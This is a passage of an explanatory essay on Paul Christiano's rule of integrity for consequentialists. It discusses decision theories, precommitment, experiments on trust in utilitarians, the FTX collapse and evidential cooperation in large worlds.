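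In *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, Greene and Levinstein consider people who reason alike, rather than people who predict each other. They call two decisions algorithmically dependent if both come from the same or similar reasoning, so that if one had been different, the other would have been too. Their theory, generalized act consequentialism, counts an act as right if its expected consequences are the best available, or good enough. You calculate those expectations with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. For each act, you ask what would happen if your way of reasoning recommended it to everyone who used that reasoning in the same situation.

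For example, Jimmy wants a can of cola from a company whose mine is making local people ill. One can makes no difference to the mine, so under CDT he may as well buy it. But if he concludes that he may buy it, so will everyone who reasons like him, and a boycott that might have closed the mine never happens. He therefore shouldn't buy it. By the same reasoning, taking a pebble from a beautiful beach is wrong only if many similar people will visit.

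In a more complicated case, Umberto believes there will be a catastrophe if more than a third of the people who reason like him have children. They can't all safely have children, but they don't all need to abstain either. Under the theory, Umberto should have a child only if he thinks his desire for one is in the strongest third of the group.

Greene and Levinstein reject EDT because it lets too many correlations count for or against an act. A voter might think that her favourite candidate will win only if a depression is already on its way. Her vote for him would then be bad news, though neither she nor anyone who reasons like her can affect the economy. EDT also gives her no reason to vote if she is certain that his other supporters will.

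The theory's weak point is deciding who counts as similar. Greene and Levinstein leave this to the ethicist, and suggest choosing a level of similarity that matches our moral convictions. If Jimmy counts only a handful of people as similar, he may buy the cola. They criticise rule consequentialists for arbitrarily assuming that 90 per cent of people accept the moral rules, but their own theory needs a choice that matters at least as much. If Ben thinks that thousands of people would reason as he does about a promise and a food bank, he has to weigh thousands of broken promises against thousands of slightly better-staffed food banks. The larger numbers don't settle the matter unless the broken promises do more damage together than the sum of their separate damage, as they would if people stopped relying on each other.

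### Whether a good policy makes the act rational

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and based a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, on his report. He argues that they confuse a useful disposition with a rational act. Suppose that a blackmailer could ruin you and wants $1 to keep quiet, and that you will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT you should refuse, because someone who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz thinks refusing is insane, since you are already being blackmailed and nothing you choose can change that. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker should keep his $1,000, and your friend's trust is no reason not to read her diaries.

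Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Defenders of FDT often argue instead that it succeeds, because people who follow it get rescued and seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that which theory does better depends on the comparison. Among people who already face the blackmailer, those who pay do far better. Over whole lives, selfish people might do better with FDT in a world like ours, but Schwarz gives a case where they don't. Suppose you are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and reasoned as you do. If that reasoning had led him to decide against children, you might never have existed, so under FDT you should have the child. Under CDT you would stay childless and be happier.

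One commenter objected that if predictions are perfect, a person who would refuse never gets blackmailed, so Schwarz's case is impossible. Schwarz answered that the predictors in these cases are reliable but fallible. Another commenter passed on a LessWrong argument that the person facing the threat might exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, where refusing stops the real threat from being made. Christiano told Wiblin something similar, that when standing at the cash machine he might be "inside the head of someone reasoning about me". Schwarz replied to the commenter that he is sure he is real. That seems right for ordinary promises, because your friend's hunch about your character was not a detailed simulation that could wonder whether it was you.

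A reader of *Integrity for consequentialists* raised a similar objection, arguing that an ideal utilitarian would do whatever has the best effects from now on. Christiano called this view self-defeating, because such a person should try to stop being an ideal utilitarian as soon as possible, and cited the hitchhiker case. The reader replied that if aliens threatened to torture everyone unless people gave up utilitarianism, utilitarians should give it up, but that wouldn't make it false. The reader is right about that, but the example doesn't show how a utilitarian in the hitchhiker's position could get a ride.

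Schwarz would rather change what people want than how they choose. A proud victim would sooner face ruin than give in to blackmail, and two prisoners who care equally about each other's sentences will both stay silent. People with these desires can follow CDT and still act as we would want. This works for selfish people, but Ben already cares about everyone, including whoever depends on the food bank, so making him more benevolent won't get him to Ana's flat. He would have to care about keeping his promise to her beyond the good it does, and an act-utilitarian can't count that as a reason.

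Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, suggests where such a concern might come from. On one view of rationality, yesterday's plan doesn't in itself give you a reason to follow it today. Doody argues that even so, social creatures can't help wanting to tell flattering and plausible stories about their own conduct, which gives them a present reason to avoid looking fickle. Because people internalise this desire, it could still move you when you are alone with the diaries. It may not help Ben, who could tell a very flattering story about leaving Ana in order to feed the hungry.

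### Commitments and their limits

Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes a puzzle about all such resolutions: keeping a commitment can look redundant if it is still the best option, and irrational otherwise. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, is willing to call it irrational. Since nearly everyone agrees that you would benefit from binding yourself before you meet the driver or the blackmailer, Schmied proposes a single general commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit yourself to. Once in town, you pay the driver because you have become the kind of person who does, and nobody has to claim that paying is rational.

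This comes close to Christiano's wording about how you should decide to make decisions, and it avoids much of Schwarz's objection, but the consequences are no easier to accept. Schmied adapts a case from the philosopher William MacAskill in which you must take one of two boxes. You can see that the left box holds a bomb that will burn you to death, while the right one will cover your home in glitter. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right box, and it is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. Beforehand, you would have accepted that tiny risk of death to avoid hours of cleaning, so your commitment requires you to take the left box. Schmied accepts this, and regards it as an open question whether anyone could go through with it.

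DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, doubts that people make such commitments at all. You can abandon an intention, and DiGiovanni suspects that people overestimate how much their intentions influence others' predictions. DiGiovanni quotes an example in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines rigging a bomb in the desert that will blow off his arm in town if he doesn't pay. The driver has more reason to rely on the bomb than on a sincere look, because someone who means to pay can still change his mind at the cash machine. In the earlier formula, *a* therefore has to measure how well the driver predicts what you will do. Predicting that is harder than telling whether you mean what you say.

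An updateless person also has to choose which beliefs to judge from. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto grants that updatelessness is exactly what you need if you have a prior and want to maximise expected value according to it. But your prior may be badly wrong about a complicated world, and you might bind yourself to a policy before learning enough to see that it is bad. Soto also expects updateless agents to coordinate less well. Two drivers heading towards each other may each resolve never to swerve, expecting the other to give way, and then crash because neither reconsiders.

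Christiano's rule is less exposed to this problem than full UDT. When you decide what to do with the diaries, you set aside the fact that your friend trusted you, but you keep everything else you have since learned about her and the world. If you discovered that the diaries contained evidence that could free an innocent prisoner, you could ask whether she would still have trusted someone who would read them for that reason.

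## Whether the rule makes a person trustworthy

Christiano considers a firm rule such as "my word is inviolable" too demanding, since its followers rarely promise anything, and too weak, since it binds them only to the wording of their promises. A consequentialist who wants people's trust could still adopt such a rule and justify it by its good results. *Integrity for consequentialists* opens by warning that committed consequentialists who lack a precise definition of integrity risk becoming "either short-sighted or terminally timid". Christiano says his own rule has worked much better for him than the fixed constraints he used before.

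A firm rule does have the advantage that other people can check it. If Ben promised to paint on Sunday and doesn't come, Ana knows he has broken the rule without asking why. Under the integrity rule, he may have had a reason she would have accepted in advance, so she has to find out what it was and whether it was true.

Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, put this problem into a mathematical model. People first decide whether to contribute to a shared task. Contributing normally costs *γ*, but it costs much more in times of hardship, such as illness, when the cost exceeds the benefit to others. Other people then decide whom to trust, and being trusted is worth *b*. Someone who shirks without an excuse passes for a person in hardship with probability *ε*. People also differ in patience, *δ*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much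 they value a later payoff compared with an immediate one. A person who is not in hardship contributes if:

- *δ* ≥ *γ*/[(1 − *ε*)*b*], when others excuse apparent hardship
- *δ* ≥ *γ*/*b*, when others accept no excuses

With *γ* = 0.5, *b* = 2 and *ε* = 0.4, these thresholds are about 0.42 and 0.25. People whose patience falls between them contribute only if they can't hide behind an excuse. But strictness is wasteful because, in the paper's numerical example, very patient people contribute even in real hardship, giving up 2 to give everyone else 0.75. Lie-Panis and colleagues expect lenient norms among friends and relatives and strict ones among strangers, though they collected no new data to test this.

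The integrity rule allows justified exceptions, so it resembles the lenient norm. When Ben imagines that Ana knows how he behaves and why, he in effect sets *ε* to zero. But Ana can't see his reasons, so for her *ε* may be quite high. Someone who follows the rule will therefore tend to underestimate how much trust they lose by making even an honest exception.

### Lies, unkindness and retaliation

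Christiano says he will probably lie if someone asks about something he wants to keep private and refusing to answer would reveal it. Suppose a friend has told you she is pregnant, and a colleague asks whether she is. If you refuse to answer only when the truth is yes, your refusal reveals the secret.

A forum reader suggested also refusing to answer some harmless questions, so that nobody can tell which refusals matter. The more often you do this, the less a refusal reveals. Suppose the colleague thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that your friend is pregnant. If you always refuse to answer when she is pregnant and refuse half the time when she isn't, your refusal raises the colleague's estimate to about 18 per cent. If you always refuse in both cases, the estimate stays at 10 per cent.

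By Christiano's own test, lying protects the secret no better than a habit of refusing to answer. A colleague who knew that you would answer no in either case would learn nothing from your answer, and their estimate would again stay at 10 per cent. The real colleague doesn't know this and ends up believing something false, whereas a habit of refusing deceives nobody. But someone who doesn't already have that habit still faces Christiano's choice between lying and giving the secret away.

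Christiano is at least open about his exceptions. He thinks none of them should surprise anyone who has read his definition, and he promises to interpret integrity the way he would want you to think he does.

The rule also allows unkindness that the person affected would accept, such as a candid reference for a former employee who knows that referees are candid. Christiano finds it hard to be really mean, and he wanted a precise rule partly so that he could be mean when it was a good idea.

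Suppose a builder takes a £500 deposit and never starts work, expecting that you won't spend £800 on a court case to recover it. He would have done the work if he had known you would sue anyway, so in 2016 Christiano would have been inclined to retaliate by suing. Christiano was keen on revenge only against conduct that was wasteful for society as well as bad for him. A readiness to retaliate may reassure honest people, but it also gives them something to fear, because it relies on judging motives, and a builder who fell ill could look much like one who never meant to start.

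### Whose expectations count

In *Taking integrity literally*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman asks what the rule implies if you are hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. You rely on your neighbours' cooperation, and they would be dismayed to learn that you opposed the murder of the Jews. If you choose as if they knew, their dismay counts against hiding the family. Hoffman thinks it should have no moral weight, or almost none.

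Taken literally, Christiano's rule forbids any rescue that depends on secrecy, because his "everyone" includes the police. If the police had known that you would hide the family, they would have searched your house, and hiding the family would have saved nobody. A consequentialist can reply that the family's lives easily outweigh the goodwill of neighbours who want them dead, but that reply doesn't address what the police would have done.

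In a reply that Hoffman quotes, Christiano says you only have to imagine your neighbours learning that "you would behave subversively" if you were a dissident or had drastically different views about what is good, not that you are a dissident. The conditional could be true of a loyal citizen too, so it doesn't give the police a reason to search your attic.

Hoffman answers that even this was dangerous to reveal under the Nazis, who distrusted independent thinkers, including those who agreed with them. Many conformist groups treat having any principles as a sign of disloyalty. Hoffman argues that if you choose as if such a group knew your character, a sufficiently violent one can make you give up your principles.

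Christiano's reply still improves on the literal rule. The police might suspect you, but they wouldn't know about the family, and you could weigh their suspicion against several lives. Counting that suspicion at all is still strange, since it would arise only from knowledge the police don't have.

Hoffman suspects that the solution is to distinguish the cooperative side of a relationship, where people try to reveal information, from the adversarial side, where they try to conceal it. Even enemies have a cooperative side, for example when they keep a channel open for surrender. Christiano's essay leaves room for this distinction, because he commits to being someone you will be glad to have dealt with, but only "to the extent I want to interact with you". But Ben could then decide that Ana is an adversary whenever a promise to her becomes inconvenient.

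Habryka (2019), in *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality*, considers whom to be answerable to. If you answer to the general public, you can act only on principles simple enough for everyone to accept. If you answer to a few like-minded friends, they may not notice when you depart from what you profess. Habryka recommends a small group that you trust to examine your conduct closely, preferably in a way that outsiders can observe, as auditors and charity boards do. A rescuer could answer to other members of the resistance and ignore the neighbours. Ben would have to include people who might take Ana's side.

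Even with the right audience in mind, you have to guess honestly what they would think. Christiano had suggested elsewhere that people running late give overoptimistic arrival times because they want to look good but won't consciously lie. Hoffman used to do this and largely stopped by asking himself when he would arrive instead of concentrating on arriving on time. The same wishful thinking could persuade Ben that Ana wouldn't have minded.

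The forum reader who thought that trust follows ordinary standards of integrity also objected to imagining better-informed people, since consequentialists should care how people actually respond. Christiano roughly agreed about trust, provided that "ordinary standards" was broad enough to fit his essay. Another reader suggested that Christiano's rule already tells you to follow those standards unless you say otherwise beforehand, since you would want people to have expected you to follow them. Shared standards also save people from having to negotiate everything. This seems right about conduct, but people may also care about motives.

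### Two surgeons

*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, a forum post from August 2022, asks you to choose between two equally skilled surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Neither would ever kill a patient for organs, Andrew because he finds murder abhorrent and his colleague because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. The post predicts that most people would choose Andrew. He would have to abandon his whole morality before he killed you, whereas his colleague would only have to misjudge the risk or correctly conclude that there was none.

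Even a low error rate matters because the question comes up so often. If the colleague decided afresh whether to kill each of 10,000 patients, and wrongly chose to kill once in every 10,000 decisions, he would on average kill one patient.

Christiano concludes that consequentialists often have reason to acquire side constraints, which are limits on what they do that they don't weigh against benefits. He recommends this only if the extra trust is worth more than the good they will sometimes have to pass up.

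A surgeon who followed the integrity rule would be safer than the colleague, because he would judge the killing as if his patients had known about it, however small the risk of discovery. Christiano grants that integrity may solve the problem, but people could still distrust someone who values it only for its results, since that person might later come across an argument for making an exception. He suggests that consequentialists could come to value integrity for its own sake.

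This change is hard to make. The post says it should be more or less irrevocable, but its only practical advice is to embrace common-sense moral feelings, or at least not override them. One commenter compared the difficulty to that of Pascal's wager, where seeing that a belief would benefit you doesn't enable you to believe it.

Another commenter asked why the colleague shouldn't pretend to be like Andrew. The reply was that people discuss their moral views and can read each other a little, so a perfect imitation may be impossible. Someone else thought anger might be harder to fake than calculated disapproval. But a consequentialist can be genuinely outraged by a patient's murder, so anger isn't a very good way to tell the two surgeons apart.

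### Experiments on trust

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, ran two experiments using games with real money. In one, people could look up the exact cost of helping someone before deciding whether to help. In the other, the researchers timed how long people considered the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating if others could see how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

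This favours Christiano's habit of acting with integrity without calculating. It is less encouraging for someone who visibly calculates before keeping each promise.

*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reports five studies of how people react to consequentialist moral judgements, using dilemmas such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. People rated those who refused to sacrifice him as more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money. Everett and colleagues suggest that judgements against such sacrifices make a person more attractive as a partner, and that evolution may have favoured them for this reason. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a successful repeat by Bostyn and Roets in 2017.

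Everett and another group of colleagues then ran four studies with 2,086 people in all, reported in *The costs of being consequentialist* (2018). They separated willingness to harm one person for the sake of many from impartial beneficence, which means giving everyone's welfare equal weight. People preferred less impartial friends and spouses but had no such preference for political leaders. Ben's temptation to favor the food bank is impartial in this sense, so Ana might trust him less for it even if she would vote for him.

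People's suspicions may also be mistaken. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, used a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to hand to another, who then decides how much to return. Players trusted people more if they had refused to sacrifice someone in a hypothetical dilemma, handing them 11.5 percentage points more on average, according to the figures in Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2019), *Correction*. But those who had refused were no more trustworthy when it was their turn to return money.

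A larger study complicates the idea that people generally distrust consequentialists. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) recruited 1,400 North Americans and analysed the answers of 930, after excluding many who had failed a comprehension question. Each participant played nine trust games, starting each with 10 credits. They knew nothing about their first partner. For each of the other eight, they read how the partner had supposedly answered a dilemma about venting gas from a hospital room full of patients into one with a single soldier. Half of these partners had chosen to sacrifice the soldier.

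| Participant's own answer | Extra credits for a partner who would sacrifice the soldier |
|---|---|
| Sacrifice the soldier | +2.66 |
| Spare the soldier | −1.49 |

People mostly trusted those who agreed with them. Most participants favoured the sacrifice, so on average they trusted utilitarian partners more. Bostyn and colleagues think earlier studies found the opposite partly because they used dilemmas in which most people reject the sacrifice. Even in the 2016 research, people trusted someone more if they would kill a wounded soldier at his request to spare him torture. The 2023 experiment used only one basic dilemma, but a pilot study with two others showed the same pattern.

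In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked Crockett whether people are drawn to those who follow moral rules or to those they can trust. Crockett replied that you can't see inside another person's head, so you infer how trustworthy they are from their judgements and decisions. Someone's view on trolley problems is weak evidence of whether they will keep your secret, and none of these experiments tested a person who follows the integrity rule. The findings on uncalculating help come closest, because they concern how people decide whether to do someone a favour.

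### After the collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Much of it had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm owned mostly by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Bankman-Fried was a self-described utilitarian and a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

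Members of the movement returned to Christiano's *Integrity for consequentialists* as they considered what had gone wrong. In March 2023, a list of lessons that called for brighter lines around honesty linked to the essay. Comments on another post about FTX linked to it twice in April 2024.

The fraud clearly fails Christiano's test. If customers had known that FTX would pass their deposits to Alameda, they would not have deposited anything, and there would have been no money to take. Bankman-Fried seems to have rejected this kind of reasoning. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he thought attempts to justify rules against lying and stealing on utilitarian grounds didn't work.

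Ellison's testimony makes it plausible that Bankman-Fried's philosophy helped him excuse the fraud, but it can't establish that his philosophy caused it. People with no interest in utilitarianism also steal from customers, and one man's conduct doesn't show how often utilitarians do. The fraud also wasn't a good bet by ordinary consequentialist standards, because it was likely to be discovered and discovery would badly damage the causes he supported.

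Even if Bankman-Fried had accepted the integrity rule, it probably would not have restrained him. If he could persuade himself that the gamble would pay off, he could probably have persuaded himself that customers wouldn't mind a short loan of their money. Habryka's advice about outside scrutiny seems more useful. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, reported that many of its companies had never held a board meeting.

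### Christiano's view six years later

Christiano still broadly endorsed the essay about six years later, in the comment where he backed away from retaliation, but his reasons had changed. In 2016 he had thought that principles like his could be judged only by their consequences. He had since become more sympathetic to other moral intuitions, and suspected that his efforts to give them a consequentialist basis had involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error". This brings him closer to Andrew, because whether he keeps a friend's secret no longer depends entirely on whether he still finds the consequentialist argument convincing.

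At the same time, he had come to find some of the consequentialist arguments stronger, partly because he was more sympathetic to evidential cooperation in large worlds. This is the idea that the universe may contain many beings who reason much as you do but have different values, and who are too far away for either of you to affect the other. Your choice is still evidence about theirs, so if you give some weight to what they care about, they are more likely to give weight to what you care about.

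Suppose that you and one such being can each produce either 10 units of what the producer values or 7 units of what you value and 7 of what the other being values. If you compromise, you give up 3 units of what you value, and you gain 7 if the other being compromises too. Under evidential decision theory, compromising is better if your choice to do so raises the probability that the other being compromises by more than 3/7, or about 43 percentage points. If many distant beings care about promises being kept everywhere, this gives you a reason to keep yours. Nobody knows what such beings value or how closely their choices match ours, so Ben can't yet use the argument to work out how much weight to give a promise.

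Christiano didn't consider this the most important justification for integrity, but he thought it slightly strengthened ordinary moral intuitions and could help clarify them in unfamiliar cases, such as what people owe to AI systems. He was less sure about the subject than he had been in 2016, but he still tried simply to behave with integrity, and considered that an unusually robust ethical conclusion.
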